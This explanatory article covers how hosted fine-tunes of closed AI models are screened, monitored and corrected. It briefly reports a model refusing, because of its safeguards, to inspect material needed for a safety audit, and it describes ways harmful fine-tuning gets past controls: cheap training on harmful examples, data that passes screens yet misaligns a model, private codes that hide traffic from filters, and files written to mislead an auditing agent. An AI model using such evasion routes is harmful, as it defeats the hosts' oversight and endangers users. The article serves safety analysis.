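# Fine-tuned models hosted by AI providers: how later safety corrections reach them

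## What a hosted fine-tune is and why a new base model does not change it

Fine-tuning means training an existing AI model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to fit it to one task or house style. Several companies sell this as a service for closed models, whose weights (the billions of learned numbers that determine the output) they do not release. The customer supplies the examples and the company runs the training. The result, called a hosted fine-tune, is a private variant of the model that the customer uses over the internet and that stays on the servers of the company or a cloud provider working with it.

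The base model under a fine-tune has normally gone through safety training, which teaches it to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends. When developers learn of a new jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to answer requests it would normally refuse) or decide that some category of request needs stricter handling, they revise that training for the next model. Fine-tunes of the previous model may keep running for a year or more after that. Whether and how a later correction reaches them depends on who holds the weights and how fine-tuning changed those weights.

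A hosted fine-tune involves a developer that trained the base model, a host that runs the servers holding the fine-tune, and a customer that supplied the training data. The developer and host are often the same company, but Microsoft hosts fine-tunes of OpenAI's models, and Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers fine-tuning of Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, as listed in AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*. A developer that tightens its standard may therefore have no direct access to some of the fine-tunes built on its models.

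### From uploaded examples to a model name

OpenAI is now closing its fine-tuning service in stages. *Supervised fine-tuning*, its customer guide, describes how a job runs. The customer prepares a text file in which each line is an example conversation, with a user's message and the reply the model should give. The file needs at least ten lines, and OpenAI recommends starting with 50 good ones. The customer uploads the file, receives a file ID, and requests a job, specifying the base model, the file ID and the training method. OpenAI's servers then train the model, which takes minutes or hours. The guide's sample job makes ten passes over a tiny file and finishes about 15 minutes after it is created.

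The customer gets back a name for the fine-tune, such as ft:gpt-4.1-nano-2025-04-14:openai::BTz2REMH, and uses it in requests where the name of an ordinary model would go. After "ft", the name contains, in order, the exact dated version of the base model, the customer's organisation, an optional label chosen by the customer (empty here; OpenAI allows up to 64 characters), and an identifier.

The customer also gets some training statistics and can call intermediate versions saved during the last few passes over the data, but does not get the weights. AWS is the most explicit about this. According to its *Encryption of custom models*, the files of training metrics go to the customer's own storage, while the model goes to storage that AWS controls. A customer can encrypt the model with its own key and later disable the model by withdrawing that key, because Amazon's service can then no longer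 read it, but the customer can never download it. For OpenAI, the clearest statement is informal. In *Fine-Tuning Model new prompt to view*, a thread on the company's developer forum, a user asks how to download a fine-tune and is told that customers can only call it by name. Together AI, by contrast, lets customers download the weights of their fine-tunes with a single command, and only the holder can then filter, alter, retrain or shut down that copy.

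Hosts offer three kinds of fine-tuning. In supervised fine-tuning, the kind used in the job above, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference fine-tuning, it learns from pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, as Google Cloud describes for its Gemini models. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes its own answers, a grading program set up by the customer scores each one, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, OpenAI offers this method only for reasoning models.

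Customers can also start a second fine-tuning job from the result of the first. A fine-tune may therefore be several rounds of training away from its base model, but it is still built on the same dated version of that model.

### Adapters

Many hosts fine-tune large models by training an adapter, usually with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), because retraining every weight and storing a full copy for each customer would be expensive. An adapter is a small set of added weights that holds everything the fine-tuning changed, while the base model's own weights stay frozen.

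A language model is in large part a stack of big tables of numbers, or matrices, and it works by multiplying its internal representation of the text by one matrix after another. Take one of these matrices and call it W. LoRA replaces it with

W' = W + γAB

where A and B are two much thinner matrices and γ is a scaling factor. Behrouzi, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *NeST*, give the shapes: if W has d_in rows and d_out columns, then A has d_in rows and r columns, and B has r rows and d_out columns. The number r, the rank, is far smaller than either dimension of W. Training adjusts only A and B.

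Suppose W is 4096 by 4096, so it holds 16,777,216 numbers, and the rank is 16. Then A and B each hold 4096 × 16 = 65,536 numbers, for a total of 131,072, or about 0.8% of the size of W. Doubling the rank doubles the size of the adapter, and customers often have some control over this. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* lists a setting for adapter size, with the advice that a larger adapter can learn more complex tasks but needs more data and time.

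The product AB is a 4096 by 4096 matrix, so the weight difference, W' minus W, can be nonzero in all 16.8 million entries, even though training adjusted only 131,072 numbers. A small adapter takes little storage but may still have a large effect on behaviour.

A host can add γAB to W once and store the sum, or store the adapter separately and combine the two for each request. Google Cloud's *Adaptation of Large Foundation Models* (2023) describes a design that used separate storage. Servers loaded one frozen copy of the base model at start-up. The system sent each customer's adapter to the base model along with the customer's prompt and used it only for that request, so many customers could share one base model. These details date from July 2023, and Google reserved the right to change them.

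Not every host discloses its fine-tuning method. Microsoft states in *Customize a model with fine-tuning* that it uses LoRA, and the models it offers there include OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. Google Cloud refers to adapters for supervised tuning and names LoRA for reinforcement tuning. OpenAI tells customers of its own service only that it uses their data to update the model's weights, and AWS does not name a method on its fine-tuning page. Researchers have to guess when a host does not disclose its method. In *TRACE*, a study of how a host might repair fine-tunes after training, Li, He and colleagues (2026) assume that the host updates all the weights, partly because this is the harder case to repair.

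The guess is not very important, because a host that has kept both the base model and the fine-tune can compute the weight difference by subtraction, whichever method produced it. An adapter already stores this difference in compact form.

### Why the fine-tune stays with one snapshot

The date in the fine-tune's name identifies a snapshot, a fixed version of the base model. Customers like snapshots because software built on one keeps behaving the same way. Microsoft commits to keeping the weights of its generally available models fixed, and says that any security patches to the surrounding software will not affect outputs. Improvements in safety training therefore normally come in a new snapshot, not as changes to an existing one. OpenAI similarly says it retires older models because it launches "safer and more capable" ones.

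Users of the ordinary model can then move to the new one, and many do so automatically, since Microsoft lets customers choose between staying on one version and receiving automatic updates. A fine-tune is harder to move. Training searched for the A and B that gave the best results on the customer's examples when γAB was added to one particular W. If a host swapped in the weights of a successor, W₂, the sum W₂ + γAB would be a model that nobody had trained or tested. If the successor's matrices were a different size, the sum would not exist, because an adapter with 4096 rows cannot be added to a matrix with 5120. The old adapter might still do something useful on a closely related base model of the same shape, but this would need testing because the formula does not guarantee it.

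If the host instead leaves the fine-tune alone, its weights remain W + γAB, and neither term contains anything the developer learned while training W₂.

Microsoft's retirement schedule for GPT-4o is an example. On 31 March 2026 the company retired the August 2024 snapshot and automatically upgraded standard deployments of it to GPT-5.1. Fine-tunes of that snapshot can keep running until 1 October 2027, so customers can use weights built on the 2024 model for eighteen months after standard deployments moved to GPT-5.1. Existing customers can also make new fine-tunes of the old snapshot until at least April 2027.

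Fine-tunes also tend to start from older models. The models OpenAI lists for supervised fine-tuning are all from April 2025, while the replacement it recommends for two of them, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, belongs to the GPT-6 family. So even a fine-tune made this month would be built on a model with an earlier generation's safety training.

Apple's documentation states the dependence on one base model more bluntly, though the comparison is only an analogy because Apple's adapters run on the user's own device. *Foundation Models adapter training* says that each version of the training toolkit matches a specific version of the system model, and that app developers must train a separate adapter for each. When a developer later asked in the forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* for a version to match the 2027-numbered operating systems, the reply was that Apple no longer supported adapters on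 them.

### Repairing damage as well as adding a standard

Besides leaving the model with an out-of-date standard, fine-tuning may have weakened the base model's refusals. Behrouzi and colleagues note that ordinary LoRA fine-tuning can do this even when the customer's data is harmless. Li and colleagues treat it as a known hazard of fine-tuning services, worst when a malicious customer trains on harmful answers. Even if the data is a file of customer-service replies with nothing in it about dangerous requests, the training rewards only a better fit to those replies and does nothing to protect the refusals.

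A correction may thus need to restore the base model's original refusals and also add refusals the developer has since decided the model should make. A method can do the first without doing the second. For instance, copying the old base model's refusals back into a fine-tune only brings it up to the old base model's standard.

### Five points at which a host can act

Because the fine-tune stays on the host's servers, the host has five openings:

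1. Before release, it can screen the training examples and test the finished model. A stricter screen catches new jobs, but does nothing for a fine-tune that passed the old one.
2. Around the running model, it can filter requests and replies or add instructions to the prompt. The weights stay as they are, so one change can cover many fine-tunes at once.
3. On the weights, it can add a safety patch (a weight change prepared in advance) or put the fine-tune through more safety training. Either may disturb the skill that the customer paid for.
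4. On a newer base model, it can repeat the customer's fine-tuning from the start. The new fine-tune begins from the newer safety training, though the customer's data may wear some of that away again.
5. By shutdown, it can stop the fine-tune from answering at all, which removes the old behaviour along with everything useful.

Li and colleagues sort the research on this differently, into methods that act before, during and after the customer's training. These methods all target the weights, so their scheme excludes filters and retirement, the two tools that leave a fine-tune's weights unchanged.

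The five also differ in whether the host needs the customer's help. The host can change a filter or shut a model down alone, but to retrain on a newer base it needs the customer's examples, which it may no longer have. AWS says that it stores none of the training data once a job completes, and in Google's 2023 design the data stayed in the customer's own storage. In those cases the host still has the old fine-tune's weights, but only the customer can supply the examples needed to make the new one.

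## Screening the training data and the finished model before release

A host can most easily stop an unsafe fine-tuned model before anyone uses it, because the customer doesn't depend on it yet. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports that training OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, led it to answer most harmful requests. Training on popular datasets with nothing harmful in them also weakened the model's refusals, though by less. So a host has to catch customers who want a harmful model and also detect when an honest customer's data has weakened the model's refusals.

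### From the usage rules to the release decision

Hosts start by checking the customer. They set usage rules and can cut off customers who break them. Microsoft, for instance, may throttle or suspend an account that shows severe or repeated abuse. Hosts can also verify customers' identities, which makes it harder for someone to return under a new name after a ban, but neither measure reveals what is in a training file.

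OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service and has stopped admitting new users, so anyone who wants to train a harmful model there now needs an account that already has access.

The next check is an automated scan of the uploaded file. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was among the most advanced models its customers could fine-tune, describes a scan that covers four categories: violence, sexual content, hate and fairness, and self-harm. If the scan finds content above a set severity level, the job fails before training starts. The customer pays nothing and gets a message that names the categories and asks for corrected data.

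OpenAI also scans training files, although its customer guide covers only the later test on the finished model. Customers know the scan mainly from its error message. One customer quotes it in *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, a long thread on OpenAI's developer forum: the file "contains too many examples that violate OpenAI's usage policies", or is an attempt to create outputs that violate them. "Too many" implies a threshold, but the message doesn't give the threshold or identify the offending lines.

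After training, the host tests the finished model. OpenAI tests it in 13 categories, including threatening harassment, instructions for self-harm, advice on illegal acts, propaganda, and sexual content involving minors. Each category has its own pass mark. If too many of the model's answers fail in any category, OpenAI blocks the fine-tune and tells the customer which categories it failed. OpenAI's guide doesn't give the pass marks, and some of its definitions are circular. For example, it defines the category "advice" as advice that violates OpenAI's policies.

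The guide refers customers who need help fixing a blocked model to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public document on how its models should behave. The link leads to the May 2024 version, which OpenAI has since revised several times, so a customer who followed it would be training towards an old standard.

Microsoft tests the finished model by simulating a conversation with it, using the same four categories as the file scan and the same approach it uses for base models. If the model fails, Microsoft names the categories, suggests that the customer review the data and resubmit, and does not bill them. Customers cannot change the thresholds Microsoft sets, even if they have permission to loosen the filters on live traffic. *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI* (Ayala, 2025; "RAI" stands for responsible AI) describes one such case. Ayala's organisation had approval to modify its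 live filters and was training a classifier that needed violent examples, but Microsoft's check rejected the file over what appear to be 70 of them. Ayala asked whether the approval could extend to training, which the terms of Microsoft's guide do not allow.

Neither OpenAI's guide nor Microsoft's describes an appeals process. A customer who thinks the check is wrong can change the data and try again, or write to support.

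Google's documentation covers screening in much less detail. Google Cloud's steps for tuning a Gemini model go straight from choosing a dataset to training. An optional evaluation afterwards measures qualities that the customer picks, such as fluency. Google may well screen jobs under its general abuse rules, but a customer following these steps would not learn what could get a job refused.

OpenAI tests a finished fine-tuned model for safety before deciding whether the customer may use it. In a job log that a customer posted in February 2026, in the forum thread *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, the system validated the files in seven seconds, trained for 47 minutes, created the fine-tuned model, and then began evaluating it against OpenAI's usage policies.

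### What customers report about blocked jobs

Customers have posted many complaints about these checks on OpenAI's forum, but other people cannot inspect their data, and few customers post about a job that went through. The complaints are useful for learning what kinds of failure happen, but not how often.

The OpenAI forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system*, which had 43 replies by August 2025, opens with an academic who wanted to train GPT-4o mini to classify political statements, some of them crude. OpenAI's moderation scan blocked the training data, although OpenAI had accepted the same task for GPT-3.5. Its support team sent a general message recommending the removal of problem examples, which would have made the results useless for comparison with the earlier model. The academic then tried a public benchmark of political tweets from 2018, and the scan blocked that too.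 One poster asked OpenAI to whitelist a dataset and had heard nothing almost three weeks later. Another post reports a month without a reply from either the researcher access team or the safety team.

Support also suggested checking the data beforehand with OpenAI's Moderation API, a public service that scores text for harmful content. Customers found it a poor guide to what the scan would accept. One removed the 17 examples out of 900 that the service had flagged and got the same error. Another's file was rejected although none of its examples scored above 0.12. A third got some flagged examples through the scan. *Fine-tuning blocked by moderation system* also includes a customer who cut a file from 120 lines to 15 before OpenAI accepted it.

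The same complaint appears in *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected* (August 2025) and *Fine-tuning blocked* (October 2025). In the October case, the customer applied a threshold of 0.001, far stricter than normal, and the Moderation API still flagged nothing. OpenAI blocked the file for several GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o models but accepted it for GPT-3.5.

Cohen (2024), a Microsoft customer, describes a similar mismatch in *OpenAI Finetuning failed RAI checks, but moderation API didn't*. Cohen cleaned a fine-tuning file with OpenAI's moderation API, but the file then failed Microsoft's check for violence. The data included passages from films and television, and the error message did not identify which rows had failed.

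Hosts have a reason to be vague about exactly which training examples failed screening, because a customer who knew could keep editing a harmful file until it passed. But without that information, an honest customer with one unacceptable example among a thousand has no good way to find it.

Some reports suggest that the scan is also inconsistent. In *Fine Tuning API Inconsistently Blocking Jobs*, from July 2025, a customer ran two jobs at once with the same data, except that one file labelled its instructions "system" and the other labelled them "developer". One job finished and OpenAI blocked the other, although all of the data had passed the scan in earlier jobs.

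The most interesting report on whether the standards change is *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, from October 2025. A customer's fine-tuned GPT-4.1 mini failed the safety test on the finished model. The customer then retrained on an older dataset that had previously produced a passing model, using the same base snapshot, settings and random seed, and the new model failed too. The customer asked whether something had changed at OpenAI.

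This looks more like a fault than a stricter standard introduced without notice. The customer received a reply saying that OpenAI had rolled out an update to prevent the problem from happening again, and advising a wait of a day or two before retrying. Customers in *Fine-tuning Safety Evaluation Error* received an almost identical reply after the test had crashed, rather than after their models had failed it. One of them still saw errors after the announced fix.

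The test that crashed is named "refusals_v3" in the job logs, and it has broken down repeatedly. In February 2026, several customers with unrelated and, by their account, harmless datasets lost jobs to it within a short period. The log described above is from one of them. Training succeeded, but the test hit an internal error on all three attempts, and the job ended as failed. In May, *refusals_v3 moderation eval failing on fine-tuning jobs again* reported three more lost jobs on two different base models. The customer who reported them said the February problem had ended when the service recovered, without an official explanation.

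These crashes suggest that OpenAI's system fails closed, meaning it withholds a model it could not test, even though a crash is not a judgment about the model. That is the safer default, though the May customer was unsure whether it applied and asked if the fine-tune might still be usable.

In another case, a rule probably did change. After a check rejected image data for containing CAPTCHAs, the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, Lin (2025) asked in March, in *The provided data failed validation. contains CAPTCHA*, whether Microsoft had changed its threshold for them. A Microsoft forum moderator replied that OpenAI had likely made its detection stricter and suggested looking at OpenAI's documentation. If so, OpenAI's new rule already applied to new jobs on Microsoft's service, though Microsoft's moderator was guessing about the change.

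### An agent that audits the whole job

Researchers have repeatedly got harmful fine-tuning past screens like these, including screens that check each example on its own. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, October 2026) showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still misalign a small research model.

One option is to examine the data and the resulting model together. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) had an AI agent do this. The agent gets access to the training file, the fine-tuned model, and the original model before fine-tuning. It can read individual examples or have other models read and summarise the whole file. It can also write and run code, and compare how the fine-tuned and original models answer the same question. Finally, it can run a standard set of 330 harmful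 requests, either unchanged or adapted to resemble what it found in the training file.

The adapted version is there because some harmful fine-tunes behave well on ordinary test questions. An agent that has read the training file can guess when the model might misbehave and test that guess, which a fixed set of questions cannot do.

At the end, the agent gives the job a risk score from 0 to 10. It is instructed to consider whether the fine-tune refuses harmful requests, whether any harmful answers are specific enough to be useful, and whether the bad behaviour spreads beyond one subject. The host picks a threshold and treats any score at or above it as a detection.

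Egler and colleagues tested the agent on eight harmful and five harmless fine-tunes of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, all of which they made through OpenAI's own service. For the harmful ones, they chose attacks that had got past the existing defences. The result therefore shows that a determined customer could get through in 2025, but it doesn't measure what share of harmful jobs OpenAI normally stops. The harmless fine-tunes used two common datasets for general assistants, one on proteins, one in Kashmiri, and one of insecure code written for teaching.

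The agent audited each fine-tuned model 20 times, for a total of 160 audits of harmful models and 100 of harmless ones. With all its tools and a threshold of 9, it detected the harmful model in 90 of the 160 audits (56.2%) and raised a false alarm in one of the 100 audits of harmless models (1%). It detected each of the eight harmful models at least some of the time, but some far less often than others.

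These rates are less reliable than they look. When the threshold was strict enough to clear all 100 audits of harmless models, the same agent with the same tools caught only 6.2% of the harmful cases, so the main result depends on allowing one false alarm. Even if the 100 audits were independent, one false alarm would be compatible with a true false-alarm rate anywhere from almost zero to about 5%. The uncertainty is greater than that because the audits cover only five datasets, and a real host sees thousands.

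Egler and colleagues also had ten agents audit the same job and gave their reports to an eleventh, which could investigate further before settling on a score. With only two tools, reading examples and questioning the models, this arrangement caught 49.4% of the harmful cases with no false alarms. A single agent with those two tools caught 5.6%. The arrangement takes roughly eleven audits per job instead of one.

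The agent in the main experiments was Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. Egler and colleagues did not use the larger Opus 4 because its safeguards made it refuse to engage with some of the material it needed to inspect. Newer models would probably audit better, but attackers can use newer models too. A training file could also contain text meant to mislead the auditor. Egler and colleagues tried to distract the agent and failed, but they expected that a more sophisticated attacker might succeed.

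Large training sets are also difficult to audit. A typical audit lasted about 20 turns, and the agent's basic tool returns one example per turn. At the end of 2025, Google Cloud accepted training files of up to 10 million text examples for Gemini 2.5 Flash. An agent auditing a file that large would have to rely almost entirely on the summaries.

The agent had most trouble with harmless data that slightly weakens a model's safety. The Kashmiri fine-tune, for example, sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, though its answers were not very helpful or coherent. With better tools, the agent more often found such weaknesses and gave an honest customer's model a high score, because a good enough auditor can get almost any model to misbehave.

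Whether these are false alarms depends on what the host wants to know. Egler and colleagues were looking for malicious customers, so they counted a high score on the Kashmiri model as an error. But a host that wants its fine-tunes to meet a safety standard must consider the model's behaviour whatever the customer intended, and for that purpose the agent's high score may have been right. The sensible response would be to repair the model rather than accuse the customer, but a single risk score does not distinguish a malicious customer from a well-meaning one whose model is unsafe.

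### What these rates would mean for 10,000 jobs

Suppose a host receives 10,000 jobs, of which 20 are harmful. Both numbers are invented, but harmful jobs are presumably rare. At its best rates, the agent would catch 56.2% of the harmful jobs, or about 11, and miss 9. It would also stop 1% of the 9,980 harmless jobs, or about 100, so roughly nine out of ten jobs it stopped would be harmless.

| Audit | False alarms in the test | Harmful jobs caught | Harmful jobs missed | Honest customers stopped |
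|---|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, all tools | 1% | 11 | 9 | 100 |
| One agent, all tools, lower threshold | 5% | 12 | 8 | 499 |
| Ten agents and a reviewer, two tools | 0% | 10 | 10 | 0 |

Lowering the threshold is not worthwhile here because it catches only one more harmful job and stops about 400 more honest customers. The bottom row looks best, but no false alarms in 100 audits is still consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%, which would stop about 300 honest customers.

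A host could hold the 111 flagged jobs in the top row for human review instead of blocking them. At an hour each, the reviews would take one person about three weeks, which seems manageable for a host screening 10,000 jobs. Review would turn most wrongful blocks into delays and give customers something close to the appeal that OpenAI's and Microsoft's guides lack. It would not catch the 9 harmful jobs that the agent never flagged.

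The 9 could easily become more, because a customer who fails can try again. If each attempt had an independent 56.2% chance of detection, a customer would get at least one of two attempts through 68% of the time, and at least one of three 82% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, since some kinds of harmful training are much easier to spot than others. Still, the possibility of repeated attempts makes it important to verify customers, even though verification reveals nothing about the data. A ban after the first detection is much more effective if the person cannot open a second account.

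False alarms would also stop the same customers repeatedly, because an agent that wrongly flags a model trained in Kashmiri today will probably do so again next month.

### Why a stricter screen misses existing fine-tunes

A fine-tuned model that passed an earlier screen stays in service unless the host checks it again, either by rescanning its training file or by running new tests on the model.

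A host can rescan a training file only if it still has the file. OpenAI and Microsoft both keep training data until the customer deletes it. OpenAI keeps the records of fine-tuning jobs on the same terms, and its customers can also set files to expire automatically. Neither company's guide requires customers to keep the file in order to keep the fine-tuned model, so a customer who wanted to hide harmful training data could delete the file and continue using the model.

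Microsoft's customers can also put a file out of reach by encrypting their data with their own key and later withdrawing that key. Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest* warns that this prevents downloads of the training data and stops new fine-tuning, but that fine-tuned models already deployed keep answering requests until someone deletes the deployment. At AWS, by contrast, withdrawing the key disables the model.

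Google's customers choose the Cloud Storage bucket that holds the original training file, and Google Cloud stores a transformed copy of the dataset in the region where the job ran. AWS stores no training data after a job completes, so it has no copy of its own to scan again.

Screening is also harder when one company develops a model and another hosts it. Microsoft does not make customers' training data available to OpenAI. If OpenAI decided that a type of training example was unacceptable, it could scan the files on its own platform, but only Microsoft could scan the files used for the fine-tunes that Microsoft hosts.

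Even where the files exist, the host would have to choose to rescan them. OpenAI's and Microsoft's rules on stored data cover how long the companies keep files and who may read them, but do not cover checking the files again when the standard changes.

A host can retest a fine-tuned model without the training file because it has the weights. OpenAI could, for example, raise its pass mark for advice on illegal acts and rerun its 13-category test on every existing fine-tune, but its guide describes the test only as something that happens when a job completes. Microsoft logs only whether a model was deployable, not its scores, so it would have to rerun its tests to apply a new threshold.

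A host that no longer has the training files can still test models again for harmful fine-tuning, but it should expect to find fewer than half as many cases as it would with the files. Egler and colleagues measured how many harmful cases the agent caught with each tool on its own, at the same 1% false-alarm rate. Reading the training examples caught 23.1%, running the standard set of harmful requests caught 19.4%, and questioning the models caught 1.4%. An agent that could read the examples, question the models and adapt the harmful requests to the data caught 47.7%. In the imaginary batch of 20 harmful jobs, the standard requests alone would find about 4 and the fuller audit 9 or 10.

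If a customer trains an old fine-tune further, the resulting model has to pass the test in force at that time. The file scan covers only the newly uploaded examples, so only the model test can catch any harm left over from the earlier round. Customers who are content with their fine-tune have no reason to train it again, so their models go unchecked longest.

A stricter screen at Microsoft can still protect new fine-tunes of old snapshots, but OpenAI will accept new fine-tuning jobs for only some more months. Once the last job has finished, improving OpenAI's pre-release screening will protect nobody, and any change in its safety standard will have to reach models already in use.

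## Correcting a running fine-tune without changing its weights

Besides filtering a running fine-tune's requests and replies, a host can monitor how the customer uses it, slow the customer's requests, or cut off access. Which company can take these steps depends on where the fine-tune runs.

### Who controls a fine-tune

OpenAI is the developer and host for the fine-tunes on its service, so it sets the safety standard, holds the weights and handles the traffic. Under the May 2025 version of its business contract, OpenAI may use customers' prompts and replies to provide the service, comply with the law, enforce its policies and prevent abuse. It needs the customer's agreement to use them to develop or improve its services. OpenAI could therefore search a fine-tune's conversations for dangerous answers, but it might need permission to train a correction on them, because the contract doesn't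 settle whether repairing one customer's model counts as providing the service or improving it.

Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own servers, separately from any service that OpenAI operates. OpenAI cannot see the prompts, replies or fine-tuning data there. Microsoft holds the weights, runs the filters and can suspend customers, so OpenAI would depend on Microsoft to correct a fine-tune there.

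Amazon's arrangement for Claude divided control between Amazon and Anthropic. Developers deliver their models to Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Amazon then copies the software for running and training each model into accounts that only its own staff can enter, as AWS's *Data protection* explains. Anthropic therefore had no access to customers' prompts or to the logs. But customers also accepted a contract with Anthropic, included in AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*. Under the August 2025 version, customers must follow Anthropic's usage policy and answer reasonable questions about their identity and what they use the model for. Anthropic may suspend a customer it reasonably believes is breaking the policy, and may end the contract on 30 days' notice without giving a reason.

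So Anthropic had the authority to suspend a customer but could not see the conversations that might justify it. Amazon could pass on some statistics from its abuse classifiers, but not the text of the conversations. This separation is no longer complete for every model on Bedrock. AWS now has a data setting that lets it share customers' traffic with the model's developer, and some models require that setting.

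Bedrock probably no longer hosts any fine-tuned Claude models. AWS offered fine-tuning for only one Claude model, Claude 3 Haiku, and only in one region. According to AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)*, that model reached its end of life on Bedrock on 10 September 2026, after which requests fail unless a customer has a private arrangement with the developer. Amazon both develops and hosts the other closed models on its fine-tuning list.

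Google, like OpenAI, can apply a new standard without another company's cooperation, because it develops Gemini and runs the cloud that hosts Gemini fine-tunes.

Hosts also promise customers that nobody else will get to use their fine-tunes. Microsoft makes this promise, and so does OpenAI, according to a record of its privacy page in ConductAtlas' *Fine-Tuning Data Ownership and Retention*. The promise doesn't limit what the host itself may do to the model.

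### Filters, monitoring and suspension

A filter is usually a separate model, called a classifier, that scores each request and reply for harmful content and blocks those that score too high. Microsoft applies its filters to both base models and fine-tunes while each request is being handled. Its *Configure content filters* describes four severity levels (safe, low, medium and high) in the same four categories it uses to screen training files. By default, the filters block requests and replies rated medium or high.

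Any customer can loosen this to block only high-severity content, or tighten it to block low-severity content too. Turning a filter off requires Microsoft's approval. Only what Microsoft calls managed customers may apply, and in December 2025 it was not accepting new managed customers. A separate jailbreak detector is on by default, but any customer can switch it off without approval. Customers can also choose filter settings for a single request, which override the deployment's settings.

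AWS sells configurable filters called Guardrails, which it says work with fine-tuned models. It advertises that they block up to 88% of harmful text and image content, which would leave at least 12% unblocked. Customers decide whether to use Guardrails and how to configure them, so the filters do little to stop a customer who wants harmful answers.

Amazon also runs its own abuse detection, which customers don't configure. The June 2026 version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* states that its classifiers may cover models fine-tuned on Bedrock. In that version, Amazon commits to blocking only apparent child sexual abuse material in images. For other violations, it may email customers about their use of the service and may suspend those who don't reply or won't comply. The November version that AWS publishes for its European cloud no longer mentions fine-tuned models. It mainly covers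 how long Amazon keeps traffic, including up to 30 days for everything sent to or from Claude Fable 5. Amazon may still be checking fine-tunes, but customers can't confirm this from the newer version.

OpenAI's contract forbids customers from bypassing its "protective measures or safety mitigations". It does not name any particular filter, and the wording is broad enough to cover measures placed around a fine-tuned model.

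Monitoring looks for patterns across many requests that a filter judging one exchange at a time would miss. At Microsoft, software first looks for signs of recurring abuse. It may then select a sample of the customer's prompts and replies for an AI model to review, and Microsoft employees review some of them too. Approved customers can have human review and the storage of prompts and replies turned off, though Microsoft warns that this may make detection less accurate. Automated review may still continue, and if it finds severe or repeated abuse, Microsoft can ask the customer to accept human review again or risk suspension.

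OpenAI may suspend or limit a customer's access when the law requires it, when the customer breaks the contract or OpenAI's policies, or when a security emergency makes it necessary. It must make reasonable efforts to warn the customer first and, in an emergency, to keep the restriction narrow.

Suspending a fine-tune works well when the customer is misusing it. It is a poor way to correct an honest customer's model that has fallen behind a new standard, because the customer may have broken no rule and would lose a working product. Rate limits are no better. If a fine-tune gives a dangerous answer to one request in a hundred, halving its traffic halves the number of dangerous answers, but the rate stays the same.

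### Blocking a new category of request

Suppose a developer decides that its models should no longer explain a newly discovered way to make a poison. The host can train a classifier to recognise such requests and run it on all traffic. The classifier would cover old and new fine-tunes at once, and the host could switch it off within minutes if it went wrong.

At Microsoft, the reach of such a change would depend on the severity rating the filters gave these requests. If the rating were high, the requests would be blocked for every customer except those approved to turn filtering off. If it were medium, they would also get through for customers who had chosen to block only high-severity content. Microsoft could instead add a new control to the default filter set it assigns to models, but customers who had replaced that set with a custom one might not receive the control automatically.

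The new filter would also block some people with good reasons to ask. AWS concedes in a post on its public sector blog that such safeguards cannot tell malicious intent from legitimate need, and gives the examples of police analysts reading threats and healthcare workers processing notes from a crisis. This problem is likely to be worse for fine-tunes than for ordinary models, because customers often fine-tune a model for specialised work. A filter on questions about poisons might never affect a retailer's customer-service model but block half the requests to a hospital's toxicology model. The host would then have to exempt the hospital's model, and the correction would no longer reach it.

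A determined customer could also train a fine-tune to read and write in a private code. The classifier would receive text that looked harmless or meaningless, and the model would answer as before. Filters therefore work best when the customer isn't trying to get around them.

### Correcting a model's character

Suppose the developer finds that its older models flatter people. A user tells a fine-tune that he plans to put his retirement savings into a friend's restaurant, and it replies that the plan is brave and well thought out. The reply could lead him to lose his savings, but it contains nothing violent, sexual or hateful.

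Microsoft's filters can check a model's traffic for twelve kinds of risk, including the four categories of harmful content, jailbreaks, copied text and code, and personal information. None of the twelve covers flattery or bad advice. The closest is a preview feature that checks whether a reply agrees with documents the customer has supplied. It might catch a false claim about a restaurant's accounts if the accounts were among the documents, but it would not flag flattery such as the word "brave".

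A host could use a second language model to check every conversation for undeserved praise. Current models could probably do this fairly well, but the host would have to run another model on each request. The second model would need enough knowledge of the restaurant business to assess the plan. It would also need information about what the customer wanted, since a company might have deliberately trained its fine-tune to encourage nervous beginners.

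Even with a perfect judge, the host must still decide what to do with a bad reply. Blocking makes sense when nobody should get an answer, as in the poison example. The man with the restaurant plan should get a more honest answer, which a filter cannot provide. If the fine-tune flattered users in a third of its replies, blocking all those replies would make the product useless. The host could have the fine-tune generate another reply, but the same weights might well produce more flattery.

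Adding an instruction to every prompt, such as "be candid about weaknesses in the user's plan", looks more promising. It is easy to add and can change the tone of a reply instead of blocking it. But the customer trained the fine-tune to respond in a particular way to the customer's own prompts. The extra sentence might have little effect on one fine-tune and disrupt the format of another's replies, so the host would have to test it on each. If it failed, the host would have to change the fine-tune's weights to correct the flattery while keeping the fine-tune.

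### The case for leaving the weights alone

Customers have reason to expect the weights to stay the same. Microsoft promises fixed weights for the generally available models in its catalogue, but does not say whether the promise also covers what a customer's training added to them. A customer would naturally assume that it does, since a fixed base model is not much use if the host can change the fine-tuning on top of it.

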